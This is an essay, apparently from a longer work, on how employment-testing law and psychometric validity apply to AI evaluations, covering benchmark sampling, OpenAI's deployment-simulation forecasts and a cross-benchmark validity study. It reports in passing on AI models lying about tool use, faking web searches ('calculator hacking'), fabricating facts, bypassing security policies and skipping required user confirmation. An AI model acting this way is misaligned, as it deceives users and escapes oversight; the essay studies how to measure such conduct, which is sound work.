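The closest thing to a job analysis for an AI system is a specification of intended use, which would cover who will use the system, for which tasks, with what tools and permissions, and how it must behave. A coding agent's specification might allow it to edit files and run tests in a customer's project folder but require it to ask before deleting anything. Evaluators could then list the tasks, weight them and write test cases, much as New York did. They should give extra weight to tasks where a failure would do serious harm, because weighting by frequency alone might give deletions only one test case in a hundred.

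The ALST ruling offers some support for relying on a document. Nobody has held the job of a new AI system, so its developer, like New York State, has to say what the job will be. But the state's standards were useful because they broke each general statement down into actions that an observer could see and measure. Wood criticized HumRRO for linking tasks to "reading" and "writing", which she thought described the exam about as well as "thinking" would. A specification that calls for "a helpful assistant" is just as vague. A specification also becomes less useful once people have used the system for a while, because what they ask it to do is better evidence of its job than what the developer planned.

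A general-purpose model creates a harder problem, because its developer may sell it for almost anything. New York faced a milder version when it gave kindergarten and chemistry teachers the same exam. Wood thought that finding out what all of them needed would probably be daunting. HumRRO sensibly divided teachers into 18 groups by what and whom they taught, and identified 34 tasks that were critical in every group. AI evaluators could ask programmers, nurses, translators and other groups of users what they need from a system, and look for requirements they all share.

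Some rules of conduct, such as reporting one's own errors and staying within one's permissions, would probably still apply after this exercise, but they would take different forms in each kind of work. A translator's error may be a wrong word in a contract, and a coding agent's may be a deleted database. So a general-purpose model doesn't have a definable job, but a particular deployment of it can have one. Content evidence can therefore support certifying the deployment, but not the model for every use a customer may think of.

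### What language-model benchmarks sample

AI researchers mostly test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. Their findings can be compared with the steps of a content study.

| Step | What Bean and colleagues found |
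|---|---|
| Define what the test covers | 78.2% of papers gave a definition, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Sample the tasks | 12.3% used only readily available material, and another 27.0% used some |
| Use the real work | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Check that score differences mean something | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |

About three in five benchmarks had a contested definition or none, based on the combined figures in the first row. "Harmlessness", a common target of alignment tests, is one of the contested concepts. A developer that reports a harmlessness score without saying what the word covers has started, as the makers of the LAST did, with a broad idea that nobody had tied to particular tasks.

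Convenience sampling, or using whatever material is available, can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are rough, since two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier and don't include the private tests that developers run before a release. But a newer survey suggests that safety testing still has no common plan. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that evaluators applied consistently to the leading models.

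A badly sampled test can still expose a fault, such as a model leaking a password in an artificial task. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far when they argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. But certification depends on passes, and passing a badly sampled test is weak evidence that a model will behave well in its actual work.

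### Tests made from real work

The *Guardians* court used a typing test as its example of a nearly ideal exam, because a typist does the same thing in the test as on the job. The court thought most employers could not afford to simulate more complicated work. AI evaluators can often afford to do so, since they can give an agent the same files and tools that a customer would.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, samples the work of AI agents almost as directly as a typing test samples a typist's. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

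That is strong evidence about skill, at least for work that a client can hand over as a separate project. It doesn't cover jobs that depend on working with the same colleagues for months. It also misses most conduct, because the score depends on the finished product. An agent could deliver an excellent animation after copying someone else's drawings or opening folders it should not have opened. In the 59% of projects where even the best agent fell short, a client would want to know whether it admitted the problem or presented the work as finished.

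Another approach avoids testing every job separately. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) chose 18 basic mental capabilities, such as working memory. They had a language model rate how much of each capability a benchmark question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then estimated the level of six AI systems on each capability from the questions each system got right and wrong. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their own work. Combining the capability levels with the importance ratings produces a score for how well a system suits a task.

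Asking employees about their work rather than about AI is a good idea, because they know the work and their answers won't go out of date with the next model. But New York's judges would recognize two problems. The employees rated a list that the researchers had drawn up, as the teachers did for the LAST, so any important requirement left off the list would have been missed. And working memory is a trait inferred from performance, so content evidence alone can't support the profile. Prunty and colleagues found that different kinds of work relied on a shared core of capabilities, so these look like the general qualities for which *Guardians* required proof that scores predict performance. They say the method can help choose which uses to pilot but can't replace the pilot.

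The profile also describes what a system can do, so it can't show whether an agent with an excellent memory will ask permission. To sample conduct, evaluators have to build situations that test it into the work. They could give a coding agent an ordinary project in which the quickest solution requires deleting a customer's file. They would then record every action and score whether the agent asked before deleting the file, as well as whether the code runs.

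## Whether the score predicts later conduct

A coding agent that asks permission in every test project may still delete a customer's files without asking once it is released. Content evidence can't show how likely that is. Criterion evidence addresses this directly by comparing test scores with what happens on the job.

### Two designs and one number

In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires them, and compares their scores with how they perform later. Ideally it ignores the scores when hiring, since otherwise it never learns how the low scorers would have done. In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), a ruling on a strength test for paramedics, the Seventh Circuit illustrated predictive studies with the SAT, which students take in high school and whose scores researchers later compare with the students' college grades.

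In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already have the job and compares their scores with their current performance. This is much faster, but current employees have learned on the job, and the worst performers may have left. The court thought the predictive design might be somewhat stronger, because the *Uniform Guidelines* call for extra scrutiny of concurrent studies.

Both designs produce a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the criterion. If x is a person's score, y is the same person's performance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

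r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The result is 1 if performance rises in a perfectly straight line with scores, 0 if there is no straight-line relationship, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse.

Suppose an employer finds a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and job performance, before the corrections psychologists make for narrow samples and unreliable ratings. The scores then account for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median has about a 60% chance of performing above the median, compared with 50% by chance.

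That is a poor basis for predicting how one person will do, but it can still be worth a lot to an employer that hires many people. If the employer hires the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants, the average hire will perform better than roughly 70% of the applicants would have. Some hires will be terrible, but the employer can accept that because the others make up for them.

A stronger correlation also leaves room for mistakes. The National Research Council gives a made-up example with 400 workers and r = 0.40. Of the 100 workers with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably and 2 are superior. Of the 100 with high scores, 2 perform unacceptably.

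The coefficient is also only an estimate. In a study of 44 people, an r of 0.3 is barely statistically significant, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.55.

### Albemarle's study

The Albemarle Paper Company ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, with about 650 workers. It openly reserved its skilled lines of jobs for white workers until 1964. After that, it let Black workers transfer into those lines if they passed two tests: the Beta, supposedly a measure of nonverbal intelligence, and the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used. Few passed. White workers who already had skilled jobs could keep them without passing, and some in high-ranking jobs later took the tests and failed. The official who chose the Wonderlic knew of validation studies done elsewhere, but the company did no study of its own, partly because of the cost.

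Black workers sued the Albemarle Paper Company in 1966. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) recounts that the company hired an industrial psychologist four months before the 1971 trial. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. The study covered 105 employees, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs, mostly near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors who did not know the test scores compared each employee with the others in the group, and the psychologist correlated their rankings with the scores.

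The trial court accepted the study as proof that the tests were job-related. The appeals court and the Supreme Court disagreed, although the Supreme Court left the trial court to decide what should happen to the tests. The justices found several flaws in the study, and a study of an AI system could have any of them.

The Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of the ten groups, and in two groups neither form of the Wonderlic did. The two forms were supposed to be interchangeable, but among six workers in the wood yard, one correlated perfectly with the rankings and the other had a correlation of −0.25. About half of the study's 30 coefficients were significant, when chance would have produced one or two, so the scores probably were related to the supervisors' opinions. But the company required both tests across its skilled lines without having analyzed which skills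 each job needed, so it had no basis for extending a good result from one job to another. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it found that a test predicted four of twelve kinds of misbehavior and then advertised it as a predictor of safe behavior, when it should name the four kinds.

The company gave the supervisors almost no guidance, asking only which employees "did a better job", whatever job each was doing. One supervisor could have been thinking of speed and another of attendance, and the Court saw no way to find out. AI graders face the same difficulty when they are asked whether a response is "harmful". For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, who said it was hard to get raters to agree about safety concepts. Five interviews can't show how common the problem is, but a fairly clear remedy is to ask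 graders about specific conduct. They are more likely to agree on whether a model claimed to have run a test that it never ran than on whether it was "unsafe".

Albemarle used its tests to choose people for entry-level jobs but validated them on workers in jobs near the top. The Court would have allowed this if most new employees could expect to reach the higher jobs within a reasonable time, but nobody had established that they could. Similarly, a developer might check an evaluation against a model's behavior on long research projects with the company's own engineers, then use the score to certify a chatbot that handles refunds.

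The people in the study were also experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants who would take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. For AI, the equivalent of experienced employees is models already on the market. They have been through safety training and the developer's earlier checks, so a test that ranks them correctly may not work on a new model that learned in a different way.

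Finally, the Court noted who had run the study and when. It said judges should examine "with great care" any study that an interested party closely controls during a lawsuit. A developer that tests its own model in the weeks before a planned release has a similar interest in the result.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the outcome but thought the majority was applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly. He wrote that employment tests will never be completely accurate. That is true, but several of Albemarle's coefficients were far above 0.3, and one group of eight workers produced a perfect 1.00. These coefficients were weak evidence because the groups were small and the supervisors rating the workers had no clear criteria. A coefficient of 0.3 from 500 workers whose supervisors knew what to look for would have been much better evidence.

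### What to count as later conduct

Albemarle's trouble with its supervisors is an example of what psychologists call the criterion problem. Researchers validate a test against a criterion they treat as the truth, but the criterion is itself a measurement that somebody had to design. The National Research Council calls this the most fundamental problem in this kind of research. It cites the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who in 1949 described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. Nobody can measure that goal, so researchers measure something related to it.

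The US military long validated its aptitude test against grades in training courses, which were available and reasonably reliable. The grades came mainly from written tests, so they left out skills such as handling equipment. This made them a deficient criterion, meaning one that omits an important part of the job. The grades may also have depended more on verbal ability than the job did, which would make them a contaminated criterion, meaning one that picks up something irrelevant.

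Contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor affects both the criterion and the test. An aptitude test that rewards verbal ability will predict grades that reward verbal ability, and the coefficient will look excellent even if the job is repairing trucks. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong relationship more precise.

For an AI system, the obvious criterion is misbehavior after release. Counting complaints, the obvious way to measure it, would be badly deficient because the count would include rude answers but miss lies that users never discovered. A score for the finished work alone, like the Remote Labor Index's, is also deficient because it leaves out how the agent did the work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that agents may bypass security policies or ignore a requirement to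 get the user's confirmation along the way.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with ratings of their behavior by people and by AI judges. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated with the AI judges' ratings at about 0.5, and the pattern suggested that the two shared something that the human ratings did not. The paper calls the evidence too weak to establish this. If it is true, this contamination could let a developer appear to validate a questionnaire by using AI judges that favor the same style of answer.

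### A strength test checked against another strength test

From the 1970s through 2000, Chicago hired paramedics without testing their strength. It then introduced a physical exam designed by Deborah Gebhardt, president of the testing company Human Performance Systems. Nearly 1,100 applicants took it over the next nine years, and 98% of the men passed, compared with 60% of the women. Stacy Ernst and four other women sued after failing in 2004. All five were already working as paramedics elsewhere and moving patients safely when they took the exam.

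Gebhardt had run a concurrent study with 52 Chicago paramedics who volunteered. She measured their strength and collected ratings of their work from supervisors and peers. The results did not match well. Women's ratings averaged 90% to 93% of men's, but their leg-lift scores averaged 66.4% of men's. The Seventh Circuit thought this discrepancy appeared to invalidate the strength tests.

That inference is weaker than the court suggested. Percentages on a rating scale can't be compared with pounds on a leg-lift machine. A validity study depends on whether stronger people got better ratings, though the ratings did not validate the leg lift on that measure either.

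Gebhardt set the ratings aside because she had them for only 46 of the 52 volunteers, which she considered too few, although even all 52 were fewer than the minimum of 110 participants her company had originally told the city it needed. She instead used three "work samples", exercises meant to imitate the job. Volunteers carried equipment up and down stairs, pushed a dummy over a ramp in a stair chair, and repeatedly lifted a weighted stretcher. A stair climb, an arm-endurance test and the leg lift correlated with these exercises well beyond the usual standard of significance, and those three tests became the exam.

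In 2016 the court ruled that the city had not shown the exam to be job-related. Nobody had validated the work samples, so their correlation with the exam showed only that people who did well on one set of physical tests did well on another.

The exercises also differed from the work. In the stretcher lift, one person lifted up to 220 pounds in as many as 13 cycles, which took more than four minutes, not counting rests. On the job, paramedics usually share the weight or use wheels, and about 80% of the time they carry a patient less than 100 feet. The stair-chair exercise included a ramp, but according to the plaintiffs' evidence, Chicago's hospitals had none for paramedics to use.

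One exercise, the equipment carry, was also unreliable. When volunteers repeated it, their two sets of times had a correlation of only 0.503. That is low for a measure meant to be the standard for judging a test, although the court was wrong to compare it to a coin toss.

### When AI tests vouch for each other

AI researchers often do what Chicago did. AutumnBench tests how well a model learns the workings of an unfamiliar environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) supports the test by showing that models' scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but only 0.26 with their scores on a mathematics competition. The paper cites an earlier robot study as a precedent for this check, but that study compared simulator scores with how robots performed in the real world, whereas AutumnBench's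 check compares one benchmark with others.

The high correlation is still useful because it suggests that AutumnBench and SWE-bench draw on some of the same abilities, and SWE-bench uses real software problems, which are closer to the actual work than Chicago's stretcher lift was. But the correlation doesn't show that a model with a high AutumnBench score will be more useful to a customer, and it is even weaker evidence that the model will behave well.

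*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks with one another, which reduces the risk of judging a test against a single invalid one. It found that model rankings on one measure of bias were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Such comparisons can expose a mislabeled test, but they can't show that any of the 56 predicts conduct after release, because all the data come from tests.

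The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models.

Many evaluations use one AI model to score another, which makes sense when there are a million responses to read, but the grader then needs validating too. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found no statistic for agreement between raters that corrected for chance in 26 of them. He chose the papers to illustrate various failures, so the share may be different in the field as a whole.

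Even if two graders agree, their scores may be wrong. Graders built on similar models may both give higher scores to a confident tone, and so both score a confident lie highly. Caban points out that when raters judge a distorted signal, they agree only about the distortion. Evaluators therefore need to compare the grader's scores with an independent source, such as the judgments of people who have checked whether the statements are true.

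### Forecasting a release

The nearest AI counterpart to a predictive validation study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It used a five-step method to try to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
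2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results.

Most safety tests use difficult or hostile prompts, so their failure rates alone can't predict later conduct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that a 1% failure rate on a rare kind of request leads to far less harm than the same rate on a common one. A random sample of real conversations accounts for this difference, because common requests appear in it more often. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

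The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as inventing the results of a web search or producing hateful content. Comparing the forecast and actual rates of each category for the three releases after the first gave 60 pairs. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats an error by a factor of two the same way whether the behavior is common or rare.

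They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content, such as harassment. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so that test could not predict a change.

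OpenAI could have skipped the simulation and assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but was not better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

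This makes the correlation of 0.91 less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones stay common from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change.

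Individual forecasts show more. The rates below are incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is excellent. Lying about tools had roughly tripled, and a company relying on the old rate would have had no warning. The last forecast is a serious failure. It concerns calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

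Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the part of the system they suspect was mainly responsible, so the next release will be a good test of this explanation.

The study avoids some of Albemarle's mistakes. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates. They improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new forecasts, again before seeing the real rates. Later they found two errors in their analysis, and correcting both made their method look worse. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

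The forecast still has the criterion problem, because the same AI graders labeled both the simulated and the real conversations. If the graders cannot recognize a certain kind of deception, they will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will appear accurate. For several categories, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to determine what it was doing, which may not remain possible.

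The results also cover only some kinds of use. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it simulated only one response at a time. An agent that works for hours changes files and sends messages, so a simulation has to imitate the consequences of each action. In a separate experiment with coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the researchers used another model to imitate those consequences. When that model had access to the original session, the code and other records, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one about half the time. That is encouraging, but a simulation can be realistic without accurately predicting how often an agent will do damage.

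### Many applicants and one copied system

A correlation of 0.91 isn't comparable to the 0.3 that is respectable in hiring, because each data point in a hiring study is a person. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that validating a test for people requires a sample that represents the population the test is for. If an employer has studied 500 typical applicants, the next applicant comes from the same population, so the correlation is some evidence of how well that person's score will predict their performance.

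Each data point in OpenAI's study is a kind of misbehavior in one release. The correlation shows that the simulation can distinguish common misbehavior from rare misbehavior. It doesn't show that if two companies' models take the same test, the one with the better score will behave better. Testing that would require scores and later conduct for many different models, and such data are scarce. Even a large collection has fewer independent cases than models, because models from one developer share data and methods. The 25 models in the questionnaire study, for example, came from 17 families.

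The 60 points also come from just three releases by one company, with the same graders throughout, so they are not independent. If something unusual about a release makes the simulation unrealistic, it can spoil many of that release's 20 forecasts at once. The sample for judging whether the method will work on the next model is therefore closer to three than to 60.

But a developer can watch a model handle 100,000 situations before deciding to release it, so OpenAI's simulation is more like a long trial shift than an aptitude test. The developer can sample the model's conduct directly and count how often a behavior occurs, rather than infer it from a score on something else. It still has to show that the simulation resembles actual use, because even a small mismatch can badly distort the count, as the calculator-hacking forecast shows.

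Copying also changes the consequences of a mistake. An employer that uses a test with r = 0.3 makes many separate mistakes, and its good hires offset its bad ones. A company that certifies one model makes a single decision, and every copy of the model has the same faults. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread through the many applications that depend on it. A weak hiring test is worthwhile because it improves the average across many hires, but a hospital that buys one system doesn't get that benefit.

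A simulation like OpenAI's can support a claim about a single new system, such as "In ordinary chats like last month's, we expect this model to lie about its tools about 200 times in 100,000 responses, and our past forecasts have usually been within a factor of two to five." The claim is specific about the behavior and the setting, and it includes the size of past errors. A buyer could check it a few weeks after release.

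The evidence would not support the same claim about a model from another company, or about the same model after it gains the ability to send payments. It also provides little information about very rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of one that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss it, but it would happen about a hundred times in a billion real conversations.

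## Whether the test measures the trait it names

OpenAI's forecasts cover particular behaviors in ordinary chats. Buyers usually want a broader assurance, for example that a model is honest, because they will use it in situations nobody has simulated. If honesty is a stable trait of the model, honest behavior in one setting is a reason to expect it in others. A developer that relies on this reasoning needs construct evidence, meaning evidence that its test measures honesty.

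### What a trait should predict

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what publishers should find out about a test before selling it. For a trait such as anxiety, psychologists had no undisputed criterion to predict and no agreed list of tasks to sample. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test without either. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that psychologists assume people have and reveal in their test performance. Anyone who claims that a test measures a construct has to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

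They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies can help decide which. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to students' career aims. In the example, only the predictions about anxiety hold.

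Cronbach and Meehl called the set of predicted connections a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the other measure or in the idea of the trait. People also have to agree on what the trait is. If one researcher counts only physical attacks as aggressiveness and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Researchers could disagree in the same way about "harmlessness", one of the contested concepts in the survey of 445 benchmarks.

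They doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity, but correlations can set rough limits. Suppose creativity has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%.

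Psychologists have not set AI researchers a particularly good example. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures.

### Two traits and two methods

A bank teller's score on an honesty questionnaire depends partly on their honesty and partly on how they fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating the trait from the method by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

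Suppose the bank measures its tellers' honesty and carefulness. It gives them a questionnaire about both and sends undercover customers who hand over too much cash or make mistakes on deposit slips. If the measures work well, the correlations might look like these made-up ones.

| | Honesty, questionnaire | Carefulness, questionnaire | Honesty, undercover customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefulness, questionnaire | 0.25 | | |
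| Honesty, undercover customers | **0.55** | 0.10 | |
| Carefulness, undercover customers | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

The correlations in bold are between two measures of the same trait and should be the highest. The 0.25 and 0.20 are between different traits measured by the same method and should be lower. The two correlations of 0.10 are between measures that share neither trait nor method and should be the lowest. A test can fail because it correlates too weakly with another test of the same trait or too strongly with a test of something else. If the 0.25 were 0.70 and the 0.55 were 0.15, the bank would mostly be measuring how its tellers answer questionnaires.

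Real results are rarely this tidy. Campbell and Fiske reprinted one matrix from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Scores on the same subject correlated 0.61 and 0.51 across the two kinds of question. Scores on different subjects correlated 0.63 and 0.64 when the kind of question was the same, so the form of the questions mattered at least as much as their subject. Even scores that differed in both subject and kind of question correlated 0.49 and 0.45. That might reflect general experience in workshops or a knack for multiple-choice tests, and Campbell and Fiske thought telling which would require more varied methods.

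Measures of honesty did much worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Their ratings of a classmate's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of that classmate's courtesy, but only 0.12 with the classmate's honesty score on the word test. The word test was unreliable, but correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise the 0.12 to only about 0.22. A school using either measure alone could easily have believed it was measuring honesty.

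### Where the argument stops

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validation as one of several kinds of validation. The psychologist Samuel Messick later held that all the evidence about a test belongs to a single argument about what its scores mean and whether people should use them as they do. That evidence includes content studies, criterion studies and the consequences of using the test.

Suppose the bank finds that its honesty questionnaire predicts cash shortages. On Messick's view, the bank should still ask why. If older tellers score higher and also work at quieter branches, where there is less cash to lose, the questionnaire may be useless for hiring at a busy branch.

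Messick's view describes careful science well, but there is always another explanation to rule out, and a judge has to decide at some point whether the employer has proved enough. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply psychologists' ideas of validity to AI and accept that no checklist can settle every question. They keep the kinds of validity separate and ask for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured. For example, a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as human experts. This approach suggests that a developer has done enough when it has ruled out the likely ways its claim could be false, and that it can reach that point sooner by claiming less.

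The *Uniform Guidelines* gave employers three separate ways to show that a test was valid, which are easier for courts to administer than one open-ended argument. The *Guidelines* treated construct validation as the most demanding. Psychologists in 1978 had little experience with it in employment, and the *Guidelines* warned employers to expect a long series of studies. An employer had to define the trait, show that important parts of the job depended on it, and show that the test measured it. The employer also generally needed a criterion study linking the trait, as the test measured it, to job performance.

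That last requirement gave employers little reason to choose the construct route. An employer usually needed a good criterion study to complete the construct argument, and with that study it could already defend its test in court without also studying the trait.

AI evaluators can do part of this work much more easily than employers can, because they can give dozens of tests to dozens of models. Few employers could persuade hundreds of workers to take dozens of tests each.

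### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a trait-method matrix to check a personality questionnaire for models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in September 2026, made a much larger comparison, for which Meera Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety, such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

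The researchers gave benchmarks the same label if their makers described similar purposes. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored little better than the median model, and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answer. One of the latter four told models to answer in a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions they received needed two. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

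They ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated how well each pair of rankings agreed. If two tests of refusal measure the same trait, a model near the top of one should be near the top of the other. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability labels than for safety labels. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a high rank on one test might not mean a high rank on another test of supposedly the same trait.

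The researchers also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. They used item response theory, a method that estimates a test taker's level of a trait and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

where θₘ is the model's level of the trait and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its level is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%.

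For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula once with a single level per model and once with a separate level per model on each benchmark. They then used both fits to predict the 20% of answers they had held back. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, separate levels should hardly improve the predictions.

Prediction accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate levels raised this probability by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks that share a label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks that do. Both gains are small but consistent with the rankings.

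Among the capability tests, a reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models about as similarly as two tests of the same kind did, so a developer that reports both scores may be reporting general ability twice.

Tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) distinguished the two traits, as their makers intended. Models that did better on one type of test tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. The methods can therefore detect a real distinction between traits.

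### The influence of the method

Some of the benchmarks measure bias against more than one group, so the researchers could separate the effect of the kind of bias from the effect of the test's design, much as Campbell and Fiske recommended. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the same-bias correlations between benchmarks cannot have averaged above 0.28. Random noise is a poor explanation for these low correlations, because it would have weakened the correlations within each benchmark too.

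Desai and colleagues also report that using an AI model as the grader was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than sharing a label was. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the effect of the grader is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. In that analysis, every benchmark with an AI grader tested refusal, and only one refusal test used another scoring method.

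The most troubling result for developers concerns BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because of a stereotype or just because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to the study's review of recent releases, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

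A developer could raise that score by making a model better at reasoning without making it less prejudiced. The score can still support the narrow claim that the model seldom guesses from stereotypes when a short passage leaves out the answer, but it is poor evidence that the model ranks job applicants without bias.

WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has a similar ambiguity. The researchers used 1,000 of its 3,668 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of them, and the researchers scored each refusal as wrong. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the hazardous knowledge or that it refuses to share it. The difference matters to anyone worried that an attacker will get around the refusals.

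### What the new data add to the charge of safetywashing

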